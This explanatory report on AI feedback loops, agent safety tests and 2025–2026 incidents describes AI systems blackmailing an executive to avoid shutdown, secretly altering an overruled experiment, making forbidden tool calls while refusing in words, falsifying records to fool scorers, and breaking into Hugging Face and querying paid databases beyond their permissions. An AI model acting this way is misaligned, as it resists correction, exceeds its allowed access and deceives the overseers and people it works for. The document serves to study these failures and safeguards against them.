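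Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest penalising a model during training when a probe can confidently predict its action before it reasons, which might make the reasoning matter more. But the model could learn to keep its early inclination in a form the probe can't detect. Mendi and Bent kept probes out of their training rewards to avoid optimising the measurements they used for checking. Requiring approval for each tool call avoids this problem, because the person sees the proposed change from 30 to 14 itself, whatever reasons the model has written for it.

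## What changes when outputs act on the world and the results come back

When a person must approve each of a model's tool calls, they can stop an output before it takes effect. Without that person, the tool runs at once and its result goes back into the model's input. *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, an essay by Gordon Worley, argues that AI systems that can respond to the results of their own actions are more likely to threaten humanity's survival than systems that can't.

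Worley's example is a machine that makes paperclips. An open-loop machine can carry out a good plan but can't improve it when production falls, so a person has to step in and has a chance to ask whether more paperclips are worth having. A closed-loop machine can improve the plan itself, if its designers gave it a way to respond to production figures. Worley therefore proposes restricting systems that run without a person in the loop, especially those that improve themselves or train other AI systems, and guesses that this might make people 20% safer.

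The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in this idea. No real system is perfectly open-loop, because its outputs affect the world that its inputs come from. Connecting two open-loop systems can create a closed loop. A language model with fixed weights may look open-loop but still use its context to change what it does. A person who keeps improving an open-loop system forms a closed loop with it, which could end just as badly. One reader complained that the proposal makes AI safer by making it less capable, and Worley replied that most AI safety policies do the same.

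Another reader pointed out that factories have run closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s. Their engineers limit how far and how fast the controller can change a setting. An office could similarly cap the number of files an agent can delete in one night.

### When returned text counts as feedback

A language model adds each token it generates to its input and runs again, so on a loose definition it is always in a closed loop. A reader of Worley's essay objected that in a closed loop the system also receives an evaluation of how well its output served some objective. A thermostat's temperature measurement controls the heating only because the thermostat compares it with a setting.

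The objection is right about ordinary text generation, where a model writing a poem, for example, gets back only its own words. In a tool loop, however, the evaluation doesn't need a separate component. If the prompt asks for a working program and the tool returns "3 tests failed", the model can compare the two itself. Someone could test whether the model is responding to the difference between the result and the aim by changing the result to "all tests passed" and seeing whether it stops editing. If it carries on regardless, it is getting text back but has no working feedback.

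*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) divides a control loop into sensing, decision-making and intervention, which repeat until the system reaches its goal. All three can fail, and a loop can only correct for what it senses. An agent that receives only a test report can "succeed" by deleting the tests that fail. In the backup run, the log recorded that the backup had finished but not that the archive was smaller. Chin and colleagues add that a system needs enough different responses to deal with whatever gets in its way, which they call requisite variety. Each extra tool increases the range of responses available to an agent.

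A model's output can come back by several routes, which differ mainly in speed and in what they can change.

| Route | What comes back | How soon | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own text | The tokens it has already produced | After every token | The rest of the reply |
| A human reader | Whatever the reader reports | Minutes or days | The next reply in the conversation |
| A tool | An error message, a file, a test result | Usually seconds | The next tool call |
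| Later training data | Text that the output influenced | Months or years | The weights of a later model |

A tool carries out a model's output and returns the result, even when it went wrong, whereas a human reader can refuse to follow the model's advice or forget to mention that it failed. A tool can also return hundreds of results while a person is still reading the first.

### Active inference, and what has closed the loop since 2023

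Active inference is a theory from neuroscience about how living things keep their predictions close to what they sense, either by changing the prediction or by changing the world. Someone who expects a warm room and finds it cold can accept that it is cold or close the window.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, argue that language models fit most of the theory of active inference. Pretraining reduces a model's prediction error, which corresponds to perception. The model's outputs correspond to actions, because people publish them, carry out the plans in them, pass them to other software and pick up ideas from them. All of this changes the text that later models learn from. The missing part in 2023 was fast feedback, since developers trained a new model only about once a year and few of the old model's effects reached the new one.

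Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to close this gap for commercial reasons, and listed three ways it could happen, from the loosest loop to the tightest:

1. Text written by one model ends up in the training data of the next.
2. Developers use conversations with a model to fine-tune later versions of it.
3. A model learns continuously, with its outputs and users' responses updating the weights.

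They predicted that tighter feedback loops between a model's outputs and their results would make the model more aware of itself. Similarly, a person trying to find themselves among dozens of security-camera feeds could look for someone with the right hair colour, but it would be faster to wave a hand and see which feed shows it.

Their other prediction was that models would start to make the world more like their own predictions. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier essay setting out Kulveit's version of the argument, gives an example. Suppose a model finds a very good explanation of a formula, and many users learn it and repeat it in papers and blogs. If the next model comes up with the same explanation during training, it predicts those papers better, so training reinforces whatever produced the explanation. The essay calls this part speculative and says that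 none of it requires the model to want anything.

A model's outputs can influence the documents that later models learn from, which weakens the simulator view's premise that a model can't influence the documents it has to predict. Any one explanation probably has only a small effect, because it has to spread widely and then survive the filtering of the training data.

Since 2023, tool use has done more to close the loop between a model's actions and its inputs than any of the three listed routes. Kulveit and colleagues regarded live web search and reinforcement learning as minimal versions of a closed loop. Agents now receive results after every tool call, and when models are trained on tool runs, those results can also change the weights. This is still well short of continuous learning, since the weights don't change once people are using the model.

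The feedback loop in these agents also differs from the one in active inference, which says that a system acts to make its predictions come true. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a model for completing tasks, so the model gets better at changing files and programs until they pass a check. That is enough to explain why agents are persistent, without assuming a drive to make the world more predictable.

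### What one retry is worth

Suppose an agent has to move a company's customer records to a new database in ten steps, each with a 95% chance of working. If the agent never sees the results, all ten steps have to work the first time, and the chance of that is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

If the agent detects every failure and can retry the step once, with the same 95% chance of success, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.9975¹⁰, or 97.5%, even though each attempt is no more likely to succeed than before.

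The gain depends on noticing failures and on the second attempt being worth making. If p is the chance that a step works first time, d the chance that the agent detects a failure, r the chance that the retry works and n the number of steps, the chance of finishing is

P = (p + (1 − p) · d · r)ⁿ

| What comes back | d | r | Chance of finishing ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | – | 60% |
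| Every failure, with an independent retry | 1 | 0.95 | 97.5% |
| Half of the failures, with an independent retry | 0.5 | 0.95 | 77% |
| Every failure, but half of the retries fail too | 1 | 0.5 | 78% |

Feedback makes an agent much more likely to finish a long job. With a hundred steps, the agent without feedback finishes 0.6% of the time and the one with full feedback finishes 78% of the time.

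In practice, retries are rarely independent. A wrong password will fail again, and there is evidence that language models make more mistakes once their earlier output contains some. Detecting a failure and retrying also can't undo lasting damage, such as overwritten customer records.

The formula applies whether or not anybody wants the job done. Suppose a file is locked and each new way around the lock has a 5% chance of working. An agent that reads the error message and tries something else will get through within 20 attempts about 64% of the time, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. Here the agent's ability to recover from failure works against the person who locked the file. Feedback makes a system better at reaching whatever it is pursuing, including a sub-goal that its user never mentioned and would have rejected.

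### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Developers have often tested safety by sending a model a harmful request and checking whether it refuses. A chatbot that refuses does nothing else, but an agent that refuses may also have called a tool.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six models simulated tools in six settings, including pharmaceutical research, finance and law. In the main test scenarios, users asked the model to do things it should not, such as export patients' records, often using a known trick to get around safety training. The standard instructions came in three versions: one neutral, one with an added warning to check that each action was authorised, and one that encouraged the model to use tools freely. Fixed rules determined, for each of the 17,420 usable runs, whether the model had attempted a forbidden tool call and whether it had refused in its final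 message.

The first two columns of figures below give the share of harmful requests on which the model attempted no forbidden call. The last two give the share on which it refused in words but had attempted a forbidden call.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral | No forbidden call, with warning | Refused but called, with warning | Refused but called, with encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 1% | 4% |
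| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 7% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 5% | 8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 7% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 6% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 4% | 8% |

Even with the warning, models refused but still made a forbidden call in 219 runs, about 5% of the total. For somebody who relies on refusals, the relevant rate is the share of refusals accompanied by a forbidden call, which can be much higher. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79.3%), compared with 7.2% of refusals for Claude. With the warning, the share ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek.

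Some of these cases are less alarming than they sound. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the last message, which came after the tool calls. A model may have opened the records and then withheld them because of what they contained. In that case the returned result improved the reply, but the model had already accessed the records. Claude also scored high partly because it rarely used tools, making no calls in 74% of runs with neutral instructions. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. The tools were simulated and returned everything they held, so the study measured what models attempt rather than what a protected database would have allowed.

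Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that models produce text and choose tools through partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly affected the first. In some runs, GPT-5.2 wrote "[REDACTED]" in its message while putting the real personal details into a tool call. The separation can't be complete, because a one-paragraph warning raised the share of runs without a forbidden call for every model, and more than doubled it for three. A single line of reasoning with a bad conclusion is also enough to explain one of Claude's runs. Claude identified the request as an attempted manipulation and wrote that it should not help to bypass security, but then tried to read four passwords and keys, reasoning that the system's access controls would stop it if necessary.

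The study also compared runs in which the wrapper blocked forbidden calls with runs in which it didn't. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data for all six models, by 6 to 31 percentage points with neutral instructions. It had no detectable effect on how often models attempted the calls, though the test would have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. Cartagena and Teixeira's first impressions were that some models stopped after the wrapper blocked a call, others tried different tools, and a few reported completing work that the wrapper had blocked.

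In an earlier experiment that Cartagena and Teixeira describe, an agent that used GPT-4o to control a web browser attempted 98 of 100 harmful tasks, although the same model refused the same requests in chat.

### Questionnaires as safety tests

Many safety tests don't involve even a simulated tool. They describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue that such tests lack construct validity, meaning they don't measure what they are supposed to measure. A questionnaire about extraversion, for example, is valid only if people who score high on it also behave in an extraverted way.

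The paper illustrates the problem with a model that works inside an AI company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will replace it tomorrow with a version that has had more safety training, and that it could secretly copy itself. It is then asked whether it would. An agent in that position would instead receive colleagues' lunch plans, a fire safety policy, a cheerful email about a software update and a list of folders, with no indication that a moral choice had arisen. The agent would have to work out that the update concerned itself, and copying itself would be one of countless things it could do.

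Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young identify four differences between a model answering a questionnaire and a model acting as an agent. The agent's inputs are longer and messier, and its possible outputs are far more varied. It acts repeatedly and responds to what happens, so a harmful result can build up from steps that each look harmless. Its wrapper also changes how it processes information by prompting it to plan and giving it memory. A questionnaire is a good guide to an agent's safety only if these differences don't change the model's behaviour.

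Their empirical evidence varies in strength. Some of it shows that tools make models more capable, but not that models with tools would make different moral choices. In one study, a model with tools answered 27.3% of a set of time-related questions, compared with 3.9% for a similar model without them. Their better evidence includes an experiment in which training on human preferences made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks with tools. They describe the evidence as preliminary and accept that questionnaires may be valid for a model that people use only for chat.

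They also propose checking safety tests by training a model to have a known dangerous tendency, putting it into several wrappers and seeing whether the test detects the tendency. A questionnaire that repeatedly detected it would deserve more trust. The method wouldn't help with a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

### Whether what a model says predicts what it does

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well models predict their own behaviour. They tested 12 model set-ups from six companies on nine existing evaluations of behaviours such as sycophancy, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. For each situation, they compared how often the model did something with how often it said it would. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model's predictions tracked its behaviour perfectly, and 0 that they didn't track it at all.

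The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of the situation and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions. But asking the same models about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28, so there was no sign that a model's answers drew on special information about itself. The only consistent effect of naming the model was to lower its estimates of its own harmful behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models describe AI assistants as the training text describes them, and conclude that a model's statement that "I would not" do something should not reassure anyone.

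Observing how a model acts does not always predict its behaviour better than asking it what it would do. When Blandfort and Pawar had models act in newly written situations resembling the originals, the average correlation with behaviour in the originals was only 0.14. On the evaluation of serious agent misbehaviour, which included blackmail scenarios, the correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.19 for asking. Overall, the best predictor was what other models did in the same situations, with a correlation of 0.53.

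*AgentHabit* (2026) found a similar bias in everyday tasks. Asked how they typically deal with their own mistakes, 14 models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of answers, but in practice they admitted mistakes explicitly 22.9% of the time. A model can also fail to use a correct prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that could predict an opponent's next move in a game but didn't adjust their own moves.

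In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) report contrary results. They had five leading models rank 72 possible donation recipients and then, in separate conversations, advise users where to give money. The rankings correlated with the advice at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they had ranked low, although nobody had told them to act on their preferences.

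The link weakened when Slama and colleagues tested models on tasks instead of advice. They told the models that correct answers to reading questions would earn money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed the opposite pattern and two showed no clear relationship. In longer tasks with tools, the researchers found no sign that preferences affected performance. However, *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task depended on who would receive the resulting donation, so the question isn't settled.

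Much of this disagreement probably arises because studies differ in how closely the behaviour they test resembles the stated preference. Recommending a charity and ranking it are both short written judgements about the same thing, whereas a long task involves many steps where the preference has no bearing on what comes next. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) is consistent with this explanation. It fitted a single ranking to each of seven models' choices between outcomes. The rankings predicted 94.4% of further choices, but the preferences did not motivate the models' behaviour. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) add that when researchers force a model to choose between two options, its answers reflect both its preferences and the way the question is asked.

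A model's choices appear to predict its behaviour in other settings better than its answers to direct questions do. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models that expressed concern for others when asked directly favoured their own payoff in games more than those answers implied. But their choices in one game were useful for predicting their choices in another.

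### Keeping a predictor out of the loop

If feedback from results is what makes AI systems good at steering, developers could try to build a powerful system that never receives such feedback. The most detailed plan of this kind is Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, introduced in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) has since added a formal argument for Scientist AI's safety.

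Their Predictor estimates how likely statements are to be true, given a fixed set of data. Its training differs from that of current language models in two main ways, the first of which is how the data represent claims. If a company says its product is safe, the dataset records that the company said so, and the Predictor separately estimates whether the product is safe. This is meant to make the Predictor explain people's goals and claims as facts about those people, so that it doesn't learn to imitate them.

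The second is that nothing in training depends on what the Predictor's answers cause. Bengio and colleagues rule out both reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes and choosing between versions of the Predictor by how well each did after release. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, but training never favours one answer because of those effects.

Ordinary code around the Predictor takes any necessary actions, and a guardrail checks each output first. The Predictor estimates the probability of harm if the system acts and the probability if it does nothing, and the guardrail compares their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If acting raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds rise by about 2.3. The system withholds the output if the rise exceeds a limit that people have set.

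Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, one whose errors let harm through. Bengio and colleagues bound the probability of this:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R

They group possible Predictors by how badly each fits the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They expect R to be tiny because large-scale harm would require the Predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. They expect C to be modest because training has no signal that would lead the Predictor towards such a pattern.

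Those figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The argument also depends on a method for sorting the data, but Bengio and colleagues list only the requirements such a method must meet. The argument doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or the safety of agents that people build on top of the Predictor.

One slow feedback loop would remain, because Bengio and colleagues allow the observed effects of old predictions to enter the training data for a later Predictor. They point out that the current Predictor gains nothing from influencing those data, because its own training data are already fixed. But Kulveit's argument requires no such gain, only that training the later Predictor favours computations that fit a world the earlier one helped to shape. Whether this matters would depend on how much people relied on the predictions.

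### When people act on the answers

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a trusted system announces a 5% chance of a run on a bank, so customers stay calm and the chance really is 5%. If it had announced 90%, they would have rushed to withdraw their money and the chance really would have been 90%. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy can't determine which one to publish, even though the choice changes how likely a run is.

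Bengio and colleagues propose keeping this choice out of the Predictor. The Predictor estimates what would follow from each announcement, and the surrounding code selects one using written rules, such as preferring the safer outcome. The system still steers outcomes, but people can inspect and change the rules it uses.

The objection to oracles applies here too, because people can feed the results back themselves. A manager might ask the Predictor which advertisement would sell most, run it, report the sales and ask again. After a hundred rounds, the company and the Predictor together have steered the market.

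Bengio and colleagues accept this and claim only that the Predictor wouldn't add aims of its own, so the manager could redirect it by changing the question. This helps when the person asking has good aims and reads the answers critically, but it offers little protection if they have bad aims or follow every recommendation without reading it.

The guardrail can also become part of a loop. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that proposes installing a software patch while the Predictor, acting as supervisor, forecasts the consequences. If the guardrail rejects the patch, the agent may revise it and try again. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves 1% of harmful proposals. The chance that it approves at least one of 100 independent harmful proposals is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Similar proposals would tend to be rejected together, which lowers this chance, but an agent that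 learns from each rejection could raise it. The wrapper can reduce the risk by allowing only a few attempts before it stops the run and alerts a person.

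## Incidents and experiments in which models took unrequested actions

In 2025 and 2026, models with tools blackmailed a fictional executive, broke into a real company's servers and sent a false murder tip to a real police department, all without being asked. A wrapper can stop a run and alert a person only in situations that its designers thought of. To prevent a repeat, it helps to separate what people told the model to do, what the wrapper permitted and what the model chose, and then ask what would have happened with a different model or wrapper.

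### The email assistant that turned to blackmail

In a 2025 experiment called "Agentic Misalignment", Anthropic and outside researchers gave 16 leading models harmless but vague instructions and access to the email of fictional companies. One example of a goal was to "serve American interests", according to *Agentic misalignment* (2025), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper. In the best-known scenario, the model read that an executive planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair.

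Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash responded with blackmail in 96% of runs, according to Fortune (2025). The rate was 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. VentureBeat reports that models also blackmailed an executive when the company planned to replace them with a newer model that had the same goal, so a conflict over goals wasn't necessary for blackmail. Some of these models wrote that self-preservation was critical.

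The wrapper let the model send email, and neither a person nor a second model checked the messages. Benjamin Wright, one of the researchers, told VentureBeat that such checks remained a good way to prevent this kind of harm. A person approving each email would have seen the threat before it was sent. Changing the instructions alone helped less. The blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37% when the researchers added rules against endangering people and using personal affairs as leverage.

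### Whether the models were playing a part

The scenario resembles a thriller, with an affair, a five o'clock deadline and a machine that has read everyone's email. The models may have continued the story as a thriller would, in which case the 96% figure reflects the scenario more than how they would behave in an ordinary office.

The evidence is against one version of this objection, that the models recognised a test and did what the testers seemed to want. When the researchers had Claude judge whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was in a test. However, the researchers sorted the runs by Claude's own verdict and didn't control what it believed. A model already heading towards blackmail might have been more likely to conclude that the situation was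 real.

A better version of the argument traces the blackmail to the training text. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, which reports that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training used chats without tools. When researchers later repeated a smaller version of this training on a smaller model, its rate of harmful behaviour fell only slightly. They concluded that most of the behaviour came from pretraining and that later training had failed to remove it.

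They also trained a model on documents describing the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were unrelated to the test. This drop would be expected if the model had been imitating a stock character when it blackmailed, because the training gave it better characters to imitate.

The blackmail may therefore have come from role-play, but, as The Next Web (2026) objects, the harm is the same whether or not the model was playing a role. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a case outside the laboratory, involving an agent running in OpenClaw, a wrapper that grants broad permissions. After the maintainer of a software library rejected the agent's code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him to reconsider.

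### Results on later models

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the blackmail test. How much this shows depends on how the models were trained. When Anthropic trained a model on good behaviour in scenes very similar to the test, its rate of harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Rewriting the same responses to include reasoning about values brought the rate down to 3%. Training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave advice worked equally well with 1/28 as much data.

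Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored close to zero on the blackmail test after training on synthetic scenarios resembling it. In unfamiliar situations, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic calls training this close to a test risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. A score of zero is good evidence that a model won't blackmail the executive in the test, but weaker evidence about how it will behave in other situations.

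Lynch and colleagues went looking for other scenes. In one, the model worked as a research agent at an AI company and found records of its own objections to an experiment on another model. The project leader had overruled it and scheduled the run. The researchers put 12 models in this position, 20 times each, with these results for five of them:

| Model | Secretly changed the work | Blocked or changed it, but told the team |
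|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 | 8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 5 |

Every model had the same scene and tools, so the differences come mostly from the models. But 20 runs are too few to rank the models precisely. Zero cases in 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, by the method Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars. They also developed the scene by trying versions on a few models, especially Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so another version might have led different models to act this way.

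In 12 of its 20 runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test. It acted secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference too small to show that suspecting a test affected whether it acted secretly.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to use a specified flaw in a piece of software to retrieve some data, called a flag, as proof of success. The test's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, where the flaw couldn't be used to retrieve the flag. Over the following days, a group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

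Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated the incident with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the wrapper was meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared a software installation service that wasn't designed to isolate them. Agents looking for a way to cheat on impossible tasks noticed one another through this service. About 1,200 of them then used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack.

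If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 3.5% took part in the attack. But most agents never used the board, so their absence doesn't show restraint. METR also looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in. One agent decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

The agents that joined the attack had often recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. They seem to have taken part mainly to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce a correct flag for any task, but the agents believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. They hoped data at Hugging Face would show how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't switched on any check of the agents' actions, so a correct flag would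 have been enough. Hugging Face describes the motive slightly differently, as getting answers to the test. METR points out that many agents already believed their tasks had no legitimate answer.

Some agents also volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances but give the other agents useful information. At least 20% of the agents whose records METR examined showed a clear interest in falsifying those records, and about 7% falsified them in small trials. Judging by their written reasoning, they wanted to fool the automated scorer rather than people. These percentages are uncertain because METR had to rely on AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

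A different wrapper would probably have prevented the attack. Effective isolation would have removed the message board, and checking the tasks beforehand would have removed much of the reason to cheat. The effect of using a different model is harder to judge. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but mainly on an internal model that OpenAI calls "highly-persistent" and that METR couldn't test.

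### Similar incidents with other models and edited evidence

Four cases that Anthropic found give a better idea of how much the model matters. In these cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic believes that none of the cases would have happened if the models had been isolated as intended.

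Anthropic then simulated the most serious case. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the original incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Using one of the newer models would therefore have lowered the risk considerably but not eliminated it, although Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on real systems.

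The researchers also restarted the original runs partway through and edited the evidence the model saw. Mythos 5 had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation. When the researchers added stronger signs that its surroundings were real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was a real company, and it went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

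Information about permission affected Opus 4.7's choice, as one would expect of a model that weighs reasons, but a learned habit of stopping at such signs would produce the same result. The belief Mythos 5 wrote down was a poor guide to what controlled its actions. Anthropic first reported that its models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' own statements.

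### The false tip and other actions on real websites

The third case involved no attack and no threat to the model. In an automated Anthropic test, Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. On 18 July 2026, it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, with a form for sending information to the police. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" nearby at the time, although the page didn't describe a suspect. It then submitted the form without a name or contact details.

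Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms in general. The wrapper gave the model live access to the internet. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the police as saying that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families".

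Anthropic thinks Claude was only producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. The empty name and contact fields fit this, since someone trying to influence an investigation would probably want the police to call back. The model selected a plausible thing to do with a form, apparently without taking into account that a detective might read the result.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the sensitive form as one of four kinds of incident. In the other three, Claude ran commands on outside servers, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude couldn't finish a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence.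 During one researcher's statistics project, for example, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying for access. Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had little effect on the outside world.

According to the Korean summary *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network. The company adds that it can't rely on wording alone, because people give models ambiguous tasks every day. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built software that, in tests, blocked all the described cases.

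A more cautious model might have left the police form blank, but nobody has published a comparison of how different models handle that page. The evidence for a wrapper fix is much stronger in this case, because a rule that held every form until a person approved it would have stopped the false tip, whichever model wrote it.

### How the four positions explain the cases

The simulator view explains the blackmail well. It traces the threat to a familiar character, and it would have predicted that stories about better-behaved AI systems would reduce the rate. It also fits the false tip, since people write that sort of text in such a form. It explains the Hugging Face case less well. Some of the agents' written reasoning does read like fiction, such as one agent's excitement at finding others ("OH MY GOD!"), but hundreds of agents spent days trying to satisfy a scorer, which few fictional characters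 do. Reinforcement learning is a more natural explanation, because it can teach models to pursue whatever earns a good score.

That makes the Hugging Face incident the best case for predicting systems by their goals. Someone who knew on 9 July that the agents wanted a passing score, and that they believed the scorer would read their records, could have expected them to study the scorer and try to falsify those records. Someone who knew the facts but not the agents' false belief would have expected them to submit their correct flags and finish. The intentional stance is meant to explain behaviour through beliefs, including false ones.

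It is hard to know the goals beforehand. One of the investigators wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and one of the blackmail researchers also described the blackmail results as surprising. The closest thing to an advance prediction was Soares's 2023 argument that systems able to finish long tasks would also keep finding ways around obstacles. That argument also applies to the persistence described in Anthropic's report, but not to the false tip, where there was no obstacle and the goal was to invent examples.

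People who think agency requires norms and commitments would deny that any of these models acted as an agent. They can point out that Grok 3 Beta called its own blackmail plan "risky and unethical" and went ahead, and that many of the agents that recognised the attack on Hugging Face as wrong took part anyway. Someone with commitments would give such a judgement some weight. But people also do things they believe are wrong, so this doesn't settle the question. This view doesn't predict how often a model will send a threat or join an attack, and its defenders don't intend it to.

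Treating the model and its wrapper together as the agent is most useful for preventing such actions. Each case depended on permission to send email without review, use a shared service, or submit forms on the live internet, and someone could have withheld that permission. Someone who examined only the models would have missed these permissions. But permissions don't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly changed the experiment in 11 of 20 runs while most of the other models never did.

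The Hugging Face case also doesn't fit neatly with the idea of one model in one wrapper. The message board outlasted individual runs, so the agents had a shared memory that none of them had alone. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments made while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that METR picked at random had received work that originated with that agent. The group steered outcomes in a way that no single agent could have, using a message board that nobody had designed.

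### Who is liable for what a model does

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The suit alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and that it misled people about its safety practices. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the legal grounds are a state law against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights that a community shares.

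Both grounds concern the company's conduct, so a court could find that OpenAI ran dangerous experiments without proper supervision, or made misleading promises about safety, and not have to decide whether a model intended anything. Bonta's complaint does use the language of agency, accusing OpenAI of training models that cheat, conceal their misbehaviour and try to deceive monitors, as quoted by Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

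OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified. It says it has since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. None of this depends on whether OpenAI's models are agents either.

The attorney general wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from them. The suit also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. If a court counted each of the 53 or more undisclosed incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total at least $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500). A court might count violations differently, but at that amount the orders would matter far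 more to OpenAI than the penalties.

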